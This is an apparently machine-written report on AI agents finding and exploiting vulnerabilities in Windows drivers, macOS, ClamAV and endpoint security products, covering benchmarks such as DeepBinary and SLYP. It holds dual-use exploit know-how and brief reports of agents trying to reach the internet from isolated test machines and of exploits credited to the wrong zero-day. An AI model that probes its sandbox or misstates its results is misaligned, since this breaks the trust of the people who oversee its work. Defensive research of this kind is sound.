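A reported vulnerability can be a false positive even when the agent's test succeeded. In work by Bajaj and colleagues, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, and had run a proof of concept for each. A second round of checking by agents cut the list in half, but people who reviewed the rest still found many false positives. Some attacks worked only in the test environment. In another case, an agent reported that one user could see another's data, when both were supposed to have access to it. The same problem would arise with flaws like Yair's, because deleting a file is a vulnerability only if the person who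 caused the deletion had no right to delete it.

Verification can also throw out real flaws. One bug in DARPA's competition caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried it once discarded a valid finding. Bajaj and colleagues warn that an agent might form ten hypotheses and drop several without checking them, perhaps because of an outdated document or something lost from its context. The user may not notice, even if one of the dropped hypotheses described a critical vulnerability.

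### A reversed comparison in Apple's kernel

XNU is the kernel of macOS and iOS. Apple publishes the source code of XNU's core but not of the drivers. Bajaj and colleagues' agent found the flaw described here in the published code, in a function that lets a program receive several network messages at once. Apple intended the function for its own software, but any program could call it.

To deliver a message, the kernel needs a list of places in the program's memory where the data should go. To save work, the code tries to reuse the previous list for the next message. It should do this only if the old list has at least as many slots as the new message needs. But the programmer wrote the comparison backwards, so the code reused the list when it had exactly enough slots or too few. When it had too few, the kernel wrote outside the memory set aside for the list.

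A comment just above the comparison says to reuse the list if it is large enough. A person or a model that knew what to look for could read the comment and the code together and see that they disagreed. With only the binary, the model would have had no comment to read and would have had to infer the intention from what the function did.

Random testing would probably have missed the error, because the overflow happens only when a message needs a longer list than the one before it. If every message needs a list of the same length, the backwards comparison gives the right answer. If the next message needs a shorter list, the code creates a new one unnecessarily, which wastes a little time but does no harm. Bajaj and colleagues point out that a fuzzer would need a harness that called this function with buffers of several sizes and also controlled the number and size of the messages arriving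 over the network. Few people would write such a harness unless they already suspected the function.

The researchers checked the agent's findings on a version of XNU built to detect memory errors. This flaw had been in macOS since version 14.0, released in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in version 26.4 in March 2026. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) thanks Adam Doupé, one of the researchers, for help with the kernel, but doesn't describe what he reported.

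### Where the researchers still needed experts

After the fuzzer had triggered the race condition in Linux, the agent worked out the cause in several hours without human help. Turning the bug into a working exploit was much harder. The agent spent two days failing to get around one of the kernel's protections, until a human expert found a way to do it using an unrelated part of the kernel. The agent then completed the remaining steps with some further guidance. Bajaj and colleagues noticed that the agent tried published techniques one after another, including some that an expert could have ruled out in advance.

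The firmware work needed people for more practical reasons. An agent asked the researchers to buy a tool for recording Bluetooth traffic, and suggested brands and models. Someone also had to handle the hardware during the tests. The agent had reported blank encryption keys in the code as a vulnerability, but it withdrew the claim after the recordings showed that the device being tested never used that part of the code.

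Most of this work used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, general-purpose models that lack the security specialisation Bajaj and colleagues attribute to Mythos and Fable 5. A stronger model might have needed less help with the Linux exploit, but a person would still have had to buy the Bluetooth recorder.

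## Results on closed-source Windows software

Agents can find flaws in programs without seeing the source code. The best evidence comes from Windows, where researchers have used agents to analyze closed-source components and checked the findings by crashing real builds. Agents find fewer flaws when the machine code comes with less information, but they still find many. It is unclear how much the source code would help, because none of these studies tested the same model on the same program with and without it.

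### Older tests

Most earlier tests of models' security skills used open-source programs with known flaws. In CyberGym, for example, an agent receives the description of a disclosed flaw and has to write a proof of concept for it. Several of these tests have become too easy. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 because the test was saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model of that name, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, where agents have to exploit known flaws.

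A model's perfect score on old flaws is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists another ExploitBench result, dated June to August 2026 and presumably based on flaws from those months, in which the model scored only 39%. The same article reports a score of 88% on SRE-Bench, where the agent answers questions about private programs that it sees only as machine code. The SRE-Bench score suggests real skill at reading binaries, but the agent doesn't have to find a flaw. OpenAI also measured its highest security scores without the safeguards in the version it sells.

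Kim and colleagues at the University of Illinois published a harder test, DeepBinary, in November 2026. In it, agents search commercial binaries for flaws that nobody has pointed out.

### How DeepBinary works

All twelve targets ship with Windows 11 and run in its kernel. They include the core of the kernel, the code that draws windows, three networking components and six drivers for file systems and storage. The smallest has about 1,100 functions and the largest nearly 35,000. The agent gets the name of one target, its Windows version, and a request to find every distinct crash it can cause. It gets no hint about where to look or what kind of flaw to look for.

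For each attempt, which the researchers call a campaign, the agent has two virtual machines. One runs Windows, where the agent's test programs have only an ordinary user's rights. The other runs a debugger that lets the agent inspect the first machine's kernel without changing it. The agent also has Ghidra, a free decompiler. It may attach disk images to the Windows machine to simulate a user opening an attacker's image file or plugging in an attacker's USB drive. The campaign ends when the model has written three million tokens (word fragments).

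Neither machine can reach the internet, so an agent can't look up a known flaw and report it as its own discovery. Some agents did try to reach websites, including Microsoft's security advisories.

A separate program checks each report by rebuilding the proof of concept and running it on four fresh pairs of machines. On two of the pairs, it usually turns on Driver Verifier, a Windows tool that, like a sanitizer, halts the machine as soon as a driver misuses memory. The other pairs run without the tool because it changes the timing that some crashes depend on. One crash in four runs is enough for a report to be accepted, though about three quarters of the accepted bugs crashed Windows every time.

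GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then reads the agent's explanation and the crash records, but not the proof-of-concept code. It assesses whether the explanation fits the crash, how serious the bug is, and whether the report duplicates an earlier one. Two reports count as the same bug if a single small fix would resolve both.

Because GPT-6 Sol was both the judge and one of the models being compared, Kim and colleagues checked its judgments on cases with known answers. It accepted all 30 genuine reports of public vulnerabilities and rejected all 30 reports in which the researchers had paired a real crash with a wrong explanation. It also recognised that 48 reports described only ten bugs, whereas grouping them by crash location, a common way to sort a fuzzer's output, would have given 20. Its severity ratings matched the vendor's 95% of the time, and every error understated the severity. Claude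 Opus 5 did nearly as well as a judge.

These checks have gaps. The researchers wrote the wrong explanations used in them, and agents' own mistakes may be harder to spot. The checks also didn't test whether the judge would merge different bugs that crash in similar ways. It sometimes does this, as human reviewers found in a second experiment when they undid seven of its 70 merges. In the main comparison, reviewers overturned only one of 277 acceptances and none of the merges.

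### What the seven models found

Seven models each ran one campaign on every target, for a total of 84 campaigns. They submitted 334 reports, of which 248 described unique bugs, though a bug that two models found counts twice in the 248. Precision is the share of a model's reports that were valid and new. Costs cover tokens only, not machines or judging.

| Model | Weights | Reports | Unique bugs | Precision | Cost per unique bug |
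|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 138 | 116 | 84% | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 65 | 56 | 86% | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 42 | 25 | 60% | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 24 | 19 | 79% | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32 | 15 | 47% | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 26 | 13 | 50% | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 7 | 4 | 57% | $23 |

The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found between 13 and 19 bugs each, while the leading closed models found between 25 and 116. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, did worst of all. The gap between open and closed models supports Nyffenegger's argument that exploit sellers are limited to weaker models. In this test, the best model they could run privately would have found about a sixth as many bugs as GPT-6 Sol.

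But all twelve campaigns with DeepSeek's model cost only $208, compared with $4,120 for Grok's set, and 47% of the bugs it found were in the two most serious classes, compared with 20% of Grok's. An attacker with little money and no access to the best closed models could still get useful results.

Low precision was not always due to invented flaws. Of the 58 reports that failed the checks, 21 had proofs of concept that wouldn't build and 12 lacked a required file. Ten of Kimi's 16 failures occurred because the build took too long. A vendor would still have to deal with such reports.

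GPT-6 Sol also kept finding bugs for longer. It found 51 in the first million tokens of each campaign, 22 in the second million and 43 in the third. Grok found 18, then six, then one, though it still submitted a dozen reports in the last stage. GPT-6 Sol was therefore still finding bugs when its budget ran out, while a larger budget would probably have yielded few more from Grok. Each model had only one try at each target, and the differences among the open-weight models are too small to mean much. When GPT-6 Sol later repeated the work, its highest and lowest totals differed by at most 21% of the average.

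### Where GPT-6 Sol's lead came from

Kim and colleagues break each model's total into three parts:

unique bugs = test runs × crash rate × unique bugs per crash

The equation is true by definition, because the crash rate is crashes divided by runs. It helps to locate the differences between models. GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 ran a similar number of tests and ended up far apart:

- GPT-6 Sol: 13,283 runs × 3.24% × 26.9% = 116 bugs (from 431 crashes)
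- GLM 5.3: about 12,600 runs × 0.60% × 17.1% = 13 bugs (from 76 crashes)

GPT-6 Sol ran only 5% more tests, but its tests caused a crash 5.4 times as often, and each crash was 1.6 times as likely to yield a new bug. These ratios multiply to its nearly ninefold lead in new bugs, and the higher crash rate accounts for most of that lead.

Grok ran only about 1,400 tests and spent most of its effort reading code, but 4% of its tests caused a crash and 45% of those crashes revealed a new bug. Kimi caused more than twice as many crashes as Grok but found only 12 bugs per hundred crashes.

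The models often looked at the right code without reporting the bugs in it. The 248 findings traced back to 154 functions, and every model looked at roughly half of these or more. GLM looked at 113 of them and reported bugs in 13. The six other models all looked at one faulty function early in their campaigns, but only GLM reported the bug, after about ten times as many tokens. Across the 84 campaigns, the number of functions an agent read had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found.

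The crash rate depends on the target as well as the model. GPT-6 Sol crashed Windows in 7.4% of runs on three drivers and in 0.8% of runs on the other nine targets.

### From Windows components to security products

Those three drivers handle two file systems, NTFS and ReFS, and a storage feature called Storage Spaces. Each parses the data that records how an attached disk image is organised. Together they accounted for 186 of the 248 findings, or 75%. Of every thousand functions that at least one model read, 33 had a reported bug in the parsers, compared with about three in the other targets, so the extra time agents spent on the parsers doesn't fully explain the difference. More than half of the bugs in the parsers were reads outside the memory set aside for the data.

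None of the twelve targets is an endpoint security product, so applying these results to sensors is an inference. It seems reasonable for scanning engines, which parse many more formats than a disk driver and take input from untrusted sources. Netskope's *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* (2026) slightly supports it, because the company's agents found kernel memory errors in its own endpoint products, though they had the source code. But a bug in a sandboxed parser would be less useful to an attacker than one in a kernel parser, and vendors differ in how thoroughly they have fuzzed their code.

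The Cloud Files driver resembles a sensor's driver more closely because it is also a file system filter. It is the smallest of the twelve targets. Four of the seven models reported bugs in it, for a total of seven findings.

A second experiment measured how much GPT-6 Sol depended on its tools, with two million tokens per campaign. With Ghidra and Microsoft's symbols, it averaged 70 bugs across the twelve targets. Without the symbols, it found 44, or 37% fewer. The result without symbols is more relevant to most sensors because Bajaj and colleagues could get Windows driver symbols only for Microsoft's own drivers. The 37% estimate is imprecise, since they ran the version without symbols only once and their 95% interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 54%.

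Without symbols, GPT-6 Sol's crash rate on the file system drivers fell from 4.0 to 1.5 per hundred runs, even though it ran more tests on them. The number of bugs per crash hardly changed. The names of functions and fields had probably helped the model work out what data the driver needs in a file. The researchers saw no clear decline on the other targets, though there were too few bugs to be sure. If scanning engines behave like the file system drivers, keeping these names private gives them some protection.

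Removing Ghidra reduced the number of bugs found by more. With only the debugger's view of the machine instructions, GPT-6 Sol found 23 bugs, 67% fewer than with Ghidra, and half of the campaigns found none. With two commercial tools, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, it found about a fifth more bugs than with Ghidra, though this difference could be due to chance. The commercial tools recovered more of the lost field names. Elze's claim that language models have removed much of the protection of obscurity therefore holds up fairly well, though some of that protection remains.

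DeepBinary's models made 21 findings in networking components from binaries alone. Microsoft's search of its own code helped its researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and authentication, four of them critical. The two searches used different models, budgets and definitions of a flaw, so comparing their results isn't a reliable way to measure the value of source code.

### How new and how serious the bugs were

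The two experiments comprised 204 campaigns, which took 4,119 hours of agents' work and cost $53,500 in tokens. After merging duplicates across all the campaigns, Kim and colleagues count 146 distinct defects as previously unknown, or about $370 per defect. The agents searched a Windows build from December 2025, and a defect counted as previously unknown if its proof of concept still crashed the September 2026 build. Microsoft may therefore have known about some of these defects but not yet released a fix.

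Of the 146, the judge and human reviewers classed 82 as able only to crash Windows and 43 as able to leak information from memory. The other 21 corrupt memory in a way that might let an attacker run code or gain privileges. Even for these, the agents only had to produce a crash, and nobody showed that a working attack was possible.

The serious bugs were more likely to have been fixed already. In the main comparison, 64 findings fell into the two most serious classes, and only ten still worked on the September build. For 48 of the others, Microsoft had fixed the exact bug the agent reported. This is good evidence that the agents' serious findings were real, but it also means that other people were finding the same bugs.

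The agents also missed many vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed 228 in these targets between January and September 2026, and the seven models' proofs of concept matched only 58 of those fixes. Chance played a large part in which defects the agents found. In the main comparison, only 16 of the 70 distinct unfixed defects were found by more than one model, and 58 of the final 146 turned up only in a single run of the second experiment. More runs would almost certainly have found more, so a vendor's clean scan does not mean that an attacker's scan would also find nothing.

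A model might also find a bug because it remembers the fix from its training data. Kim and colleagues compared the date of each fix with the model's knowledge cutoff, or with its release date if the maker hadn't published a cutoff. By this measure, up to 27 of the 248 findings (11%) could reflect earlier public fixes. For GPT-6 Sol, the figure was only five of 116. The models did not clearly do better on older fixes, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect.

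The paper estimates that the 248 findings are worth $661,000, based on the maximum bounty Microsoft offers for each class of bug. Microsoft hasn't agreed to pay this amount. OpenAI supported the experiments with a grant, and an OpenAI model both performed best in the comparison and judged it. The good results with Claude Opus 5 as judge make bias less of a concern, and the crashes don't depend on a model's opinion.

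### SLYP and Windows services

Microsoft did pay for many of the flaws found by an earlier system, SLYP. Lee and colleagues, some of whom also worked on DeepBinary, described it in May 2026. By the time of a later version of the paper, SLYP had found 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and eight in kernel drivers, and Microsoft had assigned 23 CVEs and awarded $203,000 in bounties.

The services accept requests through the Component Object Model (COM), which Windows programs use to call one another. Many COM services run with more privileges than the programs that call them. Services in security products do too, so this work is relevant to those products' internal message channels. This is again an inference, since Lee and colleagues did not study security products.

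The research concentrated on race conditions. In one print service, a function frees an old block of memory and sets up a new one. If two requests arrive at nearly the same time, one can free the memory while the other is still using it. The code looks harmless to a reader who assumes requests arrive one at a time. To spot the flaw, the agent has to account for how COM handles simultaneous requests and follow the shared data through several functions.

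The main test covered 20 COM objects with 379 functions a caller could reach, 64 of them vulnerable. Using GPT-5.4, SLYP identified all 64 with two false alarms. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, general coding agents with only basic tools for reading binaries, found 61 and 49. At its best, an improved version of an existing static analyser found 35, with 216 false alarms. SLYP still found 42 with Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the test.

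Some flaws may have been missed despite the perfect score, because the list of 64 includes only manually checked findings from SLYP, Codex and Claude Code and flaws that other researchers had reported. The scores also use each agent's best of three runs on every object, so a single run would probably score lower. The comparison with the static analyser is still informative, since these limitations would not easily explain a gap of 29 functions.

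Proving the flaws was harder than finding them. SLYP produced a confirmed crash in 27 of 40 cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 23 with GPT-5.4. Codex and Claude Code produced none with their basic tools because they couldn't run tests. When Lee and colleagues let them compile and run test programs, each produced confirmed crashes in 13 cases. With all of SLYP's tools, Codex reached 22 and Claude Code 26, almost as many as SLYP. Most of SLYP's advantage therefore came from tools that another team could build for its own agents.

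### Drivers from other companies

Sensors usually include kernel drivers that Microsoft didn't write, and good evidence about these is scarcer. Bajaj and colleagues used versions of Claude Opus to find vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Windows drivers and in some drivers from other companies. They published no counts because they were still sorting the results and reporting them to the drivers' makers.

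Before reading a driver's code in detail, their agents worked out what the driver was for and guessed what flaws a program with those features might have. Otherwise the agents tended to fix on patterns common in all decompiled code, and sometimes ignored the driver's purpose. Better decompiled code also helped. The agents raised fewer false suspicions about how the driver used a record when the decompiler correctly identified which data formed it. Where the original names of functions and variables were missing, the researchers had a model invent meaningful ones.

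The team didn't run the drivers. Agents tested their suspicions by writing symbolic execution scripts that checked whether a flaw was possible. This removed many false suspicions, such as those where an agent had overlooked a size check in another function. Attempts to produce an input that would trigger a flaw rarely succeeded. Most of the agents' suspicions were false, and a person still had to sort through them.

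A much broader and cheaper search appeared in February 2026. CNews' *Скоростное исследование стоимостью $600 выявило больше 100 «дыр» в ядре Windows* (2026) names the researchers as Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft. Dinkin, writing as ydinkin, explains in *100+ Kernel Bugs in 30 Days* that they wanted to examine drivers no researcher had bothered with. They collected 1,873 driver files from Microsoft's update catalogue, computer makers' sites and public collections, then chose 202 that looked risky for full analysis. The work cost about $600, partly because they used small models for much of it.

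The agents reported 521 potential vulnerabilities. Dinkin and Kraft confirmed 15 by hand and reported them to eight companies, including Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Dell. Only one of the 15 had received a fix and a CVE when they published. They judged that about 60% of the agents' highest-rated findings were false positives, mostly real bugs that an attacker couldn't practically exploit, and estimated that more than 100 of the 521 were probably exploitable. This estimate is the source of the "100+" in the title. CNews overstates it by presenting it as the result of manual checks.

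Dinkin gives the cost as about $4 per bug, but dividing the $600 by the 15 confirmed vulnerabilities gives $40. Neither figure includes the researchers' time, which is a large omission because testing became the bottleneck once the agents had produced more than 100 findings. Many drivers won't load without the device they control, so the researchers had to simulate the hardware. Some tests also crashed the machine for a reason unrelated to the reported flaw, and people had to work out what had happened. A sensor's driver wouldn't need special hardware, though it might need the rest of the product to be running.

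Still, $40 is very little for a confirmed flaw in a kernel driver, and Dinkin and Kraft did the work before Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 came out. Like Lee and colleagues, they found that agents improved most when they could run a test and learn whether it had worked.

### From a crash to a working attack

DeepBinary's agents stopped after causing a crash. An OpenAI experiment on Linux in October 2026 went further, using source code and a model the company had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents began with 2,308 suspected bugs, reproduced 1,724 of them, and turned 948 distinct vulnerabilities into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a standard Linux machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit.

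That success rate wouldn't carry over to the 146 Windows defects, since most of those can only crash the machine or leak information. But it does suggest that writing an exploit is less of an obstacle now than it was for the Arizona State team's agent. The agents' claims still needed checking. In an early run, reviewers found that 20 of the 200 exploits the agents reported as successful had used a different zero-day from the assigned one.

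Closed models have also improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested a different skill in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, breaking into a simulated company network with the models' safeguards off. Both Astra models succeeded in every full attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. The institute thinks open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027. If they do, exploit sellers will soon have more capable open-weight models than today's.

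## Evidence from endpoint security products themselves

Neither DeepBinary nor SLYP included an endpoint security product, so their results don't show whether AI does as well on such products as on Windows itself. In 2026, outsiders using AI found several very old flaws in ClamAV, an antivirus engine whose source code is public. There is much less evidence on closed-source commercial products. One testing firm described using language models on five of them but published no vulnerabilities. Nightmare Eclipse published exploits for products from four vendors, but press reports on the exploits don't mention AI.

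### TrustedSec's five products

In the tests Elze describes, the model did the slow parts of reverse engineering. It mapped the product, summarised what its components did and compared one version with the next. The work took days instead of weeks, but a person still had to check the output and make the judgement calls.

The products typically reached their verdicts by combining fixed patterns, rules about behaviour, lists of trusted programs, cloud lookups and small machine-learning models. Some vendors shipped hundreds of behaviour rules written in an ordinary scripting language. Several products also had legitimate operating states in which they protected themselves less or recorded less.

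This kind of knowledge helps an attacker, but it isn't a vulnerability. For example, an analyst might learn that a product raises an alert only when a program's suspicion score passes some threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold may be able to stay under it, but the product is still working as designed. The vendor would adjust the rule, and nobody would assign a CVE. A parser that writes outside its buffer does have a vulnerability, because it lets an untrusted file do something the software should forbid.

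Elze lists vulnerabilities last among seven kinds of result and gives no example of one. He doesn't say how many flaws TrustedSec found, whether any received a CVE, which products it tested or which models it used. Nobody outside the firm can check the results without these details, though there may be good reasons to withhold names while vendors work on fixes.

The time saving is also hard to interpret. Elze compares how long the tests took with how long such work used to take, not with the time a second team needed to analyse the same products without a model. A controlled test would need analysts of similar skill, the same products and an agreed point at which the work counts as finished, because otherwise a team could finish sooner by analysing the products less thoroughly. Still, the claim is modest by the standards of the field and fits what other researchers have found about models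 reading machine code.

Faster understanding may not bring a proportional rise in vulnerabilities found, either. DeepBinary's agents often read faulty code without reporting the bugs in it. Elze's account is decent evidence that obscurity protects these products less than it did, but it provides very little evidence about how many vulnerabilities AI can find in them.

### Old flaws in ClamAV

ClamAV is an open-source antivirus engine that Cisco maintains and builds into its endpoint product, Secure Endpoint. ClamAV's release notes for July, August and November 2026 list 24 new CVEs and a 2025 CVE in a bundled library (ClamAV, 2026). Between them, the notes and Cisco's 1 July advisory credit a named AI company or automated system for six of the 24 new CVEs.

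| CVE | Code with the flaw | Oldest affected version | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-20213 | unpacker for programs packed with Aspack | from 2007 | Trail of Bits with Anthropic; Calif.io with Claude; Atuin |
| CVE-2026-20214 | unpacker for programs packed with FSG | from 2004 | Trail of Bits with Anthropic |
| CVE-2026-20215 | parser for 7z archives | from 2009 | Trail of Bits with Anthropic; Niv Moshe with TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative |
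| CVE-2026-20217 | unpacker for programs packed with PESpin | from 2005 | Atuin, with Tianchu Chen of Tencent |
| CVE-2026-20345 | parser for disk partition tables | 0.98.2 | Atuin, with Tianchu Chen of Tencent |
| CVE-2026-76421 | decompression of Windows help files | 0.80 | Feng Xue and XGPT of ThreatBook |

The first four flaws were between 17 and 22 years old. Three were in unpackers, which in 2016 Ormandy had considered extremely hard to make safe. ClamAV's source was public throughout, so anyone could have found them. This supports the sceptics' view that the products were weak before AI, but it also suggests that models can find flaws that people had long missed.

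Two of the flaws, in the Aspack unpacker and the 7z parser, are integer overflows. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space. If the sizes in a file add up to more than that space can hold, the total wraps round to a small number, as an old car's odometer goes from 99,999 to 0. The program then sets aside too little memory and writes past the end of it. The flaw in the FSG unpacker is an integer underflow. Its code subtracts one from a count, and if the count is zero, the result wraps round to a very large number and a loop runs far too long.

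Claude Mythos Preview found the three flaws that Trail of Bits reported. Anthropic's public records (*ANT-2026-VVPEMVDE* (2026) for Aspack, *ANT-2026-Z477W54M* for FSG and *ANT-2026-8DRZW7VM* for 7z) show that the model found them by analysing the code without running it. Anthropic's reports contained no file that would trigger the flaws. Trail of Bits reviewed all three and judged them real, and Claude, Trail of Bits and ClamAV's maintainers each rated them high severity. The experts' review and the maintainers' fixes confirmed these flaws, in place of the recorded crash used in other tests.

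The maintainers received Trail of Bits' reports on 9 April. The patches are dated 7 May in Anthropic's records, but ClamAV released the versions containing them on 1 July, 83 days after the reports. When ClamAV fixed the next group of flaws on 7 August, Cisco said in a second advisory that the corresponding Secure Endpoint updates were due later that month.

Cisco rates the July flaws as high severity on Windows, where the scanner runs with high privileges, and medium on Linux and Mac, where it doesn't. A malicious file could stop the scanner, and a Windows machine might freeze until someone restarted it. Attackers have used similar flaws to run their own code on Windows, but Cisco had no evidence that these flaws would allow that, and said the memory protections on modern 64-bit systems usually prevent it. Cisco knew of no malicious use. An attacker would still benefit from being able to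 switch off a scanner by sending it a file, though much less than Ormandy could have benefited from Symantec's flaws.

Cisco credits three groups with reporting the Aspack flaw, and all three used automated tools. Two of them worked with Claude, so they weren't fully independent. The third was Atuin, a system that Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes as a manager agent that divides the work among specialised agents and keeps track of failed hypotheses. In Tencent's test, Atuin reproduced 84% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark using GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu AI had reported 69% for the same model running in Claude Code. If several defenders can find the same long-standing flaw within a few months of one another, an attacker with similar tools probably can too.

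### Counting the credits

AI found five of the 24 flaws on a strict reading of the credits, or 11 counting every credit that points towards AI. The exact number is unknown because some credits don't make clear whether AI was used. In its November notes, ClamAV credits four flaws to Nebula Security, which sells an AI bug-finding system called Vega, but doesn't say whether the company used Vega on ClamAV. Another credit goes to five people at the University of Sydney's Disproof AI Lab, with no mention of a tool. XGPT's name suggests a language model, but ClamAV doesn't explain what it is or what it contributed.

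Even 11 may be too low, because people who use a model can credit only themselves in a report. The November notes list Feng Xue both with and without XGPT. Credits can also differ between documents about the same flaw. ClamAV's notes credit Trail of Bits and Anthropic for the Aspack flaw but omit the other two groups.

Searching CVE records by company name has similar problems. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, found 75 CVE records containing the word "Anthropic". Only 40 credited Anthropic or researchers affiliated with it, and the rest concerned flaws in tools such as Claude Code. Such a search would also miss most of what Atuin found.

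People also kept finding flaws in ClamAV without any stated help from AI. Yazdan Soltani noticed that the engine's copy of UnRAR, a library for opening archives, had a flaw that already had a CVE from 2025. Symantec had made the same mistake on a larger scale with its open-source libraries. Hiroki Imai of Ricerca Security found race conditions in how ClamAV moves and deletes files during quarantine. If an administrator had set up the quarantine folder unsafely, someone could redirect these actions to other files. ClamAV fixed the problem in July without listing a CVE for it, and a month later had to restore quarantine functions that the July versions had broken on FreeBSD.

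The race condition in ClamAV's quarantine closely resembles the one Yair exploited in 2022. By contrast, the six flaws in the table are all memory errors in code that reads files. Six cases are too few to show that agents overlook logic errors, but they are consistent with the concern that AI has so far tended to find flaws that follow familiar code patterns.

### The gap in commercial products

No public CVE record appears to credit an outsider's AI with finding a flaw in a closed-source endpoint security product. The known AI findings in commercial products come from companies such as Netskope and Palo Alto Networks searching their own code.

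This is partly because the best-documented programme, Anthropic's, covers only open-source software, so any flaws Claude found in commercial products such as Falcon would not appear in its results. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and ClamAV is the only antivirus engine in its public list of CVEs. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic publishes details only when the disclosure period ends, so the unpublished flaws could easily include more in security software.

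Commercial products are also harder to study openly. Some vendors don't sell to researchers, and vendors sometimes fix flaws without a public identifier, as SentinelOne seems to have done with Yair's. An attacker who used AI to find a flaw would have no reason to report it. The missing CVEs therefore don't show that agents fail on these products, but they leave claims of success, including Elze's, with much less public evidence than the results for Windows.

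### Nightmare Eclipse's exploits

The most publicized exploits of 2026 came from a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse. According to the Russian magazine Xakep, the researcher was protesting how Microsoft's security response team treats people who report flaws. Microsoft replied that publishing exploits before fixes are ready puts its users at risk. The first exploits targeted Windows components, mainly Defender. From late August, the researcher also published exploits for other vendors' endpoint products.

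| Exploit | Product | Published in 2026 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | Microsoft Defender | early April | fixed in April (CVE-2026-33825) |
| RedSun | Microsoft Defender | mid-April | fixed by May, according to the researcher (CVE-2026-41091) |
| UnDefend | Microsoft Defender | mid-April | CVE-2026-45498 |
| RoguePlanet | Microsoft Defender | June | fixed in July (CVE-2026-50656) |
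| ShieldBreak | Microsoft Defender | August | fixed in early September (CVE-2026-69414) |
| HardBreacher | Kaspersky Endpoint Security | late August | fixed on 31 August |
| PrettyPrague | Avast | early September | fixed by 8 September |
| FalconFlank | CrowdStrike Falcon | 3 September | advice to turn off the affected feature |

Most of these exploits escalated privileges, so they required existing access to the machine. Attackers used the first three in real intrusions. Will Dormann, an analyst at the security company Tharros, confirmed that BlueHammer and ShieldBreak worked. Xakep's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл 0-day-уязвимость ShieldBreak, которая затрагивает Microsoft Defender* (2026) reports that, according to Dormann's analysis, ShieldBreak worked only if Defender was switched on.

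### Fixes that did not hold

Microsoft had particular trouble with RoguePlanet. It released a fix in July, about a month after the exploit appeared. iTnews' *Microsoft fixes 'RoguePlanet' Defender zero-day as researcher finds new holes* reports that the researcher soon described two more problems. One was a small leak of memory contents, which the researcher blamed on extra protections Microsoft had added with the fix. The researcher had found no way for an ordinary program to read the leaked data. The other could make Defender fill a disk. Microsoft had confirmed neither problem when iTnews published its story.

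ShieldBreak followed in August, hours after Microsoft's monthly patches, and the researcher called it a complete bypass of the RoguePlanet fix. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*, Microsoft told reporters it was investigating. In early September, Microsoft released a new version of Defender's engine, which installed automatically. Just after that month's patches, the researcher published ShieldCrash and said Microsoft had missed one place where the same problem could occur.

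Reports differ on what ShieldCrash could do. Arghire (2026), in *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*, reported that it gave full SYSTEM privileges. Xakep's *Появился новый 0-day-эксплоит ShieldCrash для повышения привилегий через Microsoft Defender* (2026) reported that the published version could read any file with SYSTEM rights but couldn't write files or open a SYSTEM command line. The magazine also reported that the researcher had chosen to release a simplified version and might extend it later. Xakep's account of the published code is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and draws on the researcher's own description.

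The series continued into the autumn. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another release on 22 September. On 13 November, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) described an exploit that combined Defender with a Windows logging component to create files using Defender's privileges.

At least two consecutive Microsoft fixes, for RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak, had therefore left a way to reach the original problem. A vendor can block the route an exploit takes without fixing the mistake that made it possible. Zhang and colleagues saw AI agents do this when writing patches, but nothing in the reports suggests that AI wrote Microsoft's fixes.

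### How the vendors responded

Kaspersky and Gen released fixes within days of the exploits. Kaspersky sent its fix through automatic updates. Gen's fix covered AVG and Norton as well as Avast. Gen told Expert Insights that it had given the fix extra scrutiny and tested it against a real sample of the exploit.

At first, CrowdStrike offered only a workaround, which was to turn off macro removal, and said a separate cloud-based check would continue to protect customers. It published its technical alert in a customer-only portal. On 10 September, Xakep reported that CrowdStrike was still studying the flaw. Kaspersky and Gen had fixed theirs by then, though the comparison is a little unfair because the flaws were different and may not have been equally easy to fix.

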